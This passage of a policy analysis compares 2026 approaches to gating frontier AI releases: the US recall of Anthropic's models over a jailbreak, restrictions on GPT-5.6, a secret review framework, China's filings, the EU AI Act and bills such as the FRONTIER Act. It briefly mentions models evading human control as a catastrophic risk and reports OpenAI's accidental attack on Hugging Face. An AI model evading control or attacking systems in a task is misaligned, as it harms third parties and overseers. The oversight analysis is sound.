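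The recall therefore turned into an approval process, in which the government tested the model before it could go back on sale. But nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps and the same standard would halt almost all new releases. It has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could adopt a similar scale and publish the score that would trigger a withdrawal.

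### GPT-5.6 and the first request before release

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, although Axios had reported the failed attempt to stop Anthropic.

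| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the government used | A binding export control directive | A request |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who could use the model at first | Nobody outside Anthropic | About 20 companies |
| When the government relented | 30 June | 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch |

OpenAI described the first GPT-5.6 customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, which is a much stronger power than being told who they are. OpenAI said it didn't want this arrangement to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. The company agreed to it because it thought cooperating was the quickest way to a broad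 launch.

OpenAI may have made the right choice, but two weeks earlier it had watched the government shut down a competitor's newest product, which made the agency's request hard to refuse. Both delays were short compared with the FDA's usual ten months, and both companies would have lost less if they had known the rules before setting a launch date.

### The framework that only participants can read

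The administration finished the framework on 1 August, the order's deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The White House still decided to keep the framework private and share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies without an invitation could not find out whether the process would apply to their next model. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right later signed a letter asking for the framework to be published.

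The nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court for the document on 1 September to find out what the framework requires, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group narrowed its request that month as part of an agreement with the government, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

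Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's answer of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and released none of them:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record dealing with its legal authority.
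- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before release. They run from 25 June to 17 September.

The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and that the partner names came from confidential customer lists. But its index shows that officials were approving early users of unreleased models until at least mid-September, well after the GPT-5.6 episode ended.

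### What critics object to

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Critics on the right had already reached a similar view in June, when the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was a preapproval regime and that the Fable and GPT-5.6 restrictions had confirmed this.

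The description fits what happened in June, but it fits the law less well, since a company that declined a review would break no rule in the order. The arrangement also lacks a main advantage of an approval gate, that a firm knows what it must show. A drug company can design its trials around the FDA's requirements, whereas Anthropic found out in June what the government wanted only after its model was on sale.

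Most of the criticism concerns secrecy. Conner lists basic questions that outsiders can't answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, likewise asks what brings a model under review and who decides. Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, because a developer could train its model on them, but the government could still publish what the tests cover, the pass mark and the appeals procedure. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists add that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to judge whether a model meets it.

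Companies also have little opportunity to appeal. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Export control law exempts decisions like the June directive from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies, though a company could still challenge a decision as unconstitutional. A lawsuit would probably take longer than the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable.

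A secret process leaves room for favouritism. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), also by Conner, gives the hypothetical example of officials giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Officials could also hold back one company's model while a competitor's went on sale. Conner's suspicion is easy to understand, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. But he accepts that another administration might have taken the same action against the company's models, and the later restriction on OpenAI is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't simply being punished.

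Favouritism could also happen without any political motive. The largest companies attended the meetings and know the rules, and Fortune (2026) reported discontent among smaller AI labs that don't know them. Early access to a powerful model also benefits the chosen partners, who can repair their systems or start building products before anyone else.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

A government that can delay a model could use that power to change the model's output. Researchers at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warn that officials could begin with reasonable safety conditions and move on to demands about political content. The company would have a strong incentive to give in, because it earns nothing from the model until officials approve it. If the conditions were secret, users might never learn why a chatbot's answers had changed.

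It is uncertain whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would stop this. The closest precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, which then required an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained his speech. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before any court settled the question.

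It is harder to argue that model weights are speech than that source code is, because programmers read and discuss source code, but nobody can read billions of numbers and understand an argument in them. But models also produce text that people read, and a rule about that text looks much more like censorship than a rule about hacking ability does. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights count as speech.

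American law already has a precedent for such protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that approves films before cinemas can show them must decide quickly, must go to court to block a film, and must prove that the film isn't protected speech. An AI law could put the same burden on the regulator whenever a refusal depended on the content of a model's output. The regulator might need more time for a refusal based on a model's ability to break into computer networks, and could show some of its evidence to the judge in private.

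### What a statute would fix

Congress could answer most of these objections with a statute that defines which models need review, sets a deadline, requires written reasons and allows an appeal to a court. The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical evidence.

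Some problems would remain. Judges often defer to the government on national security, and officials could still informally ask for things that a company felt unable to refuse. Congress could reduce the second problem by requiring agencies to disclose such requests, even if some details stayed secret for a few months. The regulator would also need permission to update its tests faster than federal rulemaking normally allows.

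Opponents can fairly add that a statute would make the power permanent, whereas the 2026 arrangement rests on an executive order that the next president could revoke in a day. But export controls would remain after a revocation, and any president could use them again with as little explanation. The choice is therefore partly between a statute with written limits and export controls without them.

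### China's gate for public chatbots

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice this covers nearly any chatbot open to the Chinese public. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The company, or an assessor it hires, tests the model and its training data against a national technical standard.
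2. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It submits the results, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, along with a way for officials to try the model.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model themselves, then pass the application to the national office.
4. If the national office accepts it, the service gets a registration number and can open to the public.

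The 2024 version of the standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as content that threatens the political system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include breaches of privacy, stolen trade secrets and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. It sets numerical pass marks:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- |
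| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last row is sensible, because without it a chatbot could pass by refusing to discuss anything difficult. The second row is much weaker. It allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, and some of the 31 risks need only 20 questions in a bank of at least 2,000, so a model could get every question about one of those risks wrong and still pass.

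This may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, which the company can correct later, but it would make no sense as a test for help with a biological weapon. The standard mostly measures a chatbot's answers to ordinary users, so officials learn little from it about whether the model could attack a computer network.

In China, a company can't lawfully open its chatbot to the public until its filing succeeds, so the filing works as an approval gate, although officials don't call it a licence. The James Madison Institute describes it as a registration process that became a licensing regime, and warns that American vetting could develop the same way.

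China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by the beginning of November 2025. Apps that use a registered model go through a lighter local procedure, which more than 300 had completed by then. China's best models are only months behind America's, so a government can evidently review hundreds of AI services without stopping the industry. This is weak evidence about a gate for catastrophic risks, though, because testing what a chatbot says about politics is far easier than finding out what an expert attacker could do with it.

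The Chinese rules also omit much of what an American approval gate would be meant to cover. They don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only to customers abroad, and they don't control what foreigners do with Chinese open-weight models after downloading them.

### Europe's duty to test and report

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers that put one on the European market must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶, so the EU's should cover many models that an American rule at that level would miss.

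The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains one way to comply. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Under the code, a developer has to consider four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, then tests the model and judges whether the risks are within those limits. If they aren't, the developer has agreed not to release the model. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release.

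Under the code, developers should have independent outsiders evaluate the model in addition to their own staff. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it advertised for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The first exception resembles the FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices, and many small changes could add up in the same way. The second is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens a developer's incentive to help create more.

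None of this gives the EU a veto over release. The developer sets its own limits, decides whether it has met them and can launch without waiting for the AI Office to reply. In June 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had an agreement with Anthropic for access to the first Mythos model, as PPC Land reported. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using the model since April.

The Commission's powers apply after a model is released. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, run its own evaluation, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the threat of such an order may be nearly as effective as a veto. The threat is much weaker for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

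American states have chosen disclosure too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 would add outside audits. None of the three makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) described an OpenAI proposal to write all three into federal law and then override the states.

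## Proposed gates for frontier AI compared

Several proposals would replace the improvised controls of June 2026 with written rules. Nearly all would have someone outside the company examine a frontier model or its developer, but they differ on whether the developer has to wait for the result.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, because it would require approval before release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that social media had already shown what happens when technology companies regulate themselves, and he wanted a law to put independent monitors inside every AI company. An approval rule would give AI developers the same reason drug companies have to keep testing until the evidence is good enough. It would also bring the delays and favouritism that opponents such as the Cato Institute expect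 from any vetting agency, so a lot would depend on its deadline, pass mark and appeals process.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, is less strict because developers would have to take part in tests but not pass them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing programme at the Energy Department that developers would have to join before putting a model on the market. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for releasing a model without complying at $1 million a day or more.

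The bill would use the test results to design a more permanent system. According to the text on congress.wiki, Congress would receive a plan within 360 days that should recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements. MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for taking that danger seriously. Testing first would help Congress choose a sensible pass mark, but until it did, a developer with a terrible result could still release its model. Developers would also have to hand over their model weights on request, which would give thieves a second place to steal them from.

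OpenAI wants compulsory testing without a government veto over releases. It announced its plan in June in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but longform.social quotes OpenAI as saying that CAISI's job should be "to conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that a stronger CAISI would help prevent harm, so the country could rely less on accountability afterwards. The same argument supports a veto, since a test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, wrote that the plan far exceeded his expectations, though he thought it understated the problem and that the details would matter a lot.

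Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the Agriculture Department places inspectors in slaughterhouses. A meat inspector can reject any carcass, but the power to stop a model would be much narrower. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as an emergency authority for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Maloy, a Republican, said that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before a powerful system goes into wide use. An approval gate would require them to do so, whereas an emergency power leaves the government to show that something is wrong.

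### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mostly assesses companies, not individual models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July after seven weeks of revising an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. Its duties increase with the size of the company:

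- A frontier developer, meaning one that has trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it. It must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also register with the government, publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did. This tier starts at revenue above $50 million and AI spending of $1 billion over three years.
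- A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI companies. This tier starts at revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of $10 billion over three years.

The yearly auditor checks whether the company kept its own promises, while the IVO judges whether those promises were good enough. This distinction would have mattered at Jensen Farms, where the auditor noticed a hazard that didn't count on his score sheet. An IVO could count a similar gap against an AI company even if the company's framework did not cover it.

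The table compares these two checks with OpenAI's plan.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it? | The planned release of one of the most capable models | Being a large developer | Being a very large developer |
| Who tests? | CAISI | An auditor the developer hires | A licensed IVO the developer hires |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, through CAISI's budget | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The bill leaves this to regulations |
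| What is the standard? | None; CAISI recommends improvements | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| Can a bad result block release? | No | No | Only if the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
| Is there a time limit? | Yes, and the developer can release the model when it expires | One audit a year; releases don't wait for it | A report at least every six months; releases don't wait for it |
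| What happens after release? | Duties based on state laws, such as incident reports | Incident reports and the next audit | The IVO keeps monitoring, and reports within seven days if an earlier finding no longer holds |

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising bill to date on the risks of frontier AI. He likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would quickly go out of date. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI, calls it the strongest AI safety proposal so far but wants some improvements. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is less favorable.

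### Who hires the verifier

The bill sets a demanding standard of independence for IVOs. An applicant gets a licence only if the Under Secretary finds that it "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The applicant must report where its money comes from and check its own staff and leaders for ties to AI companies.

The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a change in circumstances compromises that independence. An IVO must also lose its licence if models it verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It can keep the licence if it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out.

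The rules for the yearly auditor are weaker. A large developer "shall retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer "may compensate a third party for its services", but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have expertise but doesn't need a licence.

Banning plants in Gujarat from tying auditors' pay to their findings would have changed little, because a plant could hire a different auditor after an unfavorable report. The FRONTIER Act also leaves developers free to replace an auditor after an unfavorable report. It lets them choose their IVO too, and does not directly address how they pay it.

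The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be honest, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Suppose an IVO has three equal clients and would lose one by writing an honest report. If it lost its licence, it would lose all three. By the earlier honesty condition, it would then do better by being honest only if a false report had more than a one-in-three chance of being exposed. Relying on catastrophes to expose false reports would be a terrible way to reach that probability. Lawsuits add little deterrence, because the bill makes IVOs immune from nearly all claims over catastrophes. The exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

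The bill does contain a better way to catch bad reports. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If a different IVO rechecked a random sample of each IVO's work, this would resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat. The IVO must also send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't have the findings softened before the government sees them. If officials think the public version leaves out too much, the Under Secretary can review the full report. That role is close to that of an outside arbitrator, which METR's work at Anthropic lacked.

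An IVO keeps its licence if it warned about the fault, so its safest course might be to list every weakness it can think of. A report with eighty warnings would protect the IVO, but the developer couldn't tell from it which three are urgent. Clients would push for short, favourable reports instead, and neither pressure would do much to make reports accurate.

Revoking a licence could also be hard for the government. If only two IVOs were licensed and one lost its licence, the other would have to take on every very large developer. An official might tolerate a mediocre verifier to avoid that. Under the bill, the GAO would report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are, which would at least make the problem visible.

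Other designs handle payment differently. CAISI and the evaluators in the SAFE AI outline work for the government, so a developer can't replace them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the industry would fund. If the body also assigned the testers, pooling the money could remove their fear of losing a client, as the central pool did in Gujarat. But the companies could still jointly press the body for easier tests, so someone else would have to choose its leaders and guarantee its budget. The body would also need legal authority to stop a company that ignored its findings.

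*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends private verifiers on the grounds that good tests don't exist yet. It argues that licensing a new industry would attract investment and talent to develop them, while today's best independent groups depend on whatever access they can negotiate. That is a good reason to have several competing organisations, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose among them. Verifiers could instead compete for assignments from the Under Secretary, who could pay them from a levy on developers, in addition to the registration fee developers would already pay under the bill.

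### The bar for stopping a model

An IVO has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This test is nearly the same as the approval rule described earlier. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and if the model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping with a weapon or evading human control. Many small frauds wouldn't count, even if they added up to a large loss, which fits the case for leaving everyday harms to other laws.

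The definition does not specify whether a model's "anticipated benefits" include what users already get from the model it replaces. In the earlier example of a new model worth $1.3 billion a month, a verifier who counted the whole sum would tolerate more than four times as much risk as one who counted only the $0.3 billion the new model added.

It also doesn't compare releasing a model now with waiting. The earlier model with a 3% chance of a $300 billion disaster would pass, even though testing it for six months first was worth far more than releasing it immediately. The Under Secretary could fix both problems in the regulations.

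A bigger weakness is how the bill handles a model that fails. The IVO recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill fines a developer up to $1 million a day for hiding information or failing to respond, but sets no fine for not carrying out a recommendation. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory, but without them a developer could keep selling a model even if the IVO thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

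To stop the model, the government would need an emergency order, and the Commerce Secretary could issue one only for an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains that the bill lets the government see a lot but act only on large events. A disputed order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. It can restrict release, internal use or further development.
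2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, must show the developer the information behind the order, and has the burden of justifying it.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

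A court couldn't review the provisional order until the final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales before reaching a judge, compared with the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. But unlike Anthropic in June, the developer would be told the detailed reasons, and Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, adds that no federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. Officials could not use export controls as the administration did in June unless they gave a different reason. This provision is one of the best in the bill because it limits a power the government has already used.

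ARI thinks a federal law needs a fair and clearly defined procedure for pausing a model when it poses a substantial risk to public safety or when its developer breaks clear standards. The emergency order covers the most urgent risks. When a developer breaks the rules, the Attorney General could seek a fine or a court order, but getting either one might take longer than the model stays on the market.

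### When the tester runs out of time

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer can release its model if CAISI misses the deadline for evaluating it. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in June 2026 that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. Its comments, a markup of the blueprint, don't address the FRONTIER Act, which came out a month later and has no evaluation that developers must wait for before release.

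Suppose five developers each release a model every eleven weeks, or about 24 a year between them. One CAISI team that takes three weeks per model can evaluate about 17 a year. Under release by default, six or seven models a year would reach the public without a complete evaluation. If developers had to wait instead, the queue would grow by the same number, and after a year a newly submitted model would wait four or five months. A second team would solve the problem under either rule.

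The two rules differ in who would demand that second team. If models must wait for testing, developers lose money and ask Congress for more testers, as drug companies did when they agreed to pay fees to the FDA. If models are released untested, hardly anyone notices the shortage of testers, as with food inspections. The United States tried release by default for drugs in 1938, and Congress ended it in 1962.

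Release by default also gives developers a reason to cooperate slowly. A developer could hand over a model likely to raise concerns late, or send CAISI more documents than it can review in time, and let the deadline pass. The FDA avoids this for medical devices by pausing the review period while it waits for a company's answers, and an AI law should do the same.

Making every model wait has drawbacks too. The FDA's experience suggests that officials facing a deadline approve some products they should have examined longer, but an agency without a deadline could take years. A better default for when the deadline passes would depend on whether the developer can undo the release. A hosted model could go to vetted users while the tests continued, but an open-weight model would have to wait, because nobody could withdraw it if the last test went badly.

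The institute also questioned whether private assessors are needed. It thinks that with roughly five frontier developers to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. That seems right for short tests of each new model, where speed matters. It is less clearly right for long reviews of a company's security and monitoring, which need many specialists whom CAISI doesn't have.

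The FRONTIER Act also has a form of release by default, because the duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client, and the bill sets no date for that licence. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. If the law passed on 1 January 2027 and everything went well, the licensing rules would be ready by the end of June 2027. If the first licence were issued that same day, developers would have until mid-2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until the end of 2028. By then, a company that replaced its best model every eleven weeks would have released about nine more after the law passed.

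### Models and laws that the bill would shut out

The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but may only raise it. As developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass a new law to keep those models covered. A small change to the bill, letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold or add models that do well on dangerous tasks, would allow the Act to keep covering them.

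The bill better addresses dangers that arise before release, because it requires IVOs to assess the risks of internal use and large developers to send the government a summary of those risks about every three months. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models in response to OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face. Senator Mark Warner had introduced another bill on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility. It would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

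The sharpest argument has been over state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the override. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

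The narrower version still stops states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The audit clause covers any rule that requires a developer to get certification "or other approval" before releasing a model. So California couldn't create an approval gate for catastrophic risks even though the federal bill doesn't contain one. Obernolte argues that developers need clear, uniform rules rather than a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is a reasonable concern, since fifty gates with fifty sets of tests would be much slower than one. The SAFE AI outline would instead let states adopt stronger protections than the federal minimum.
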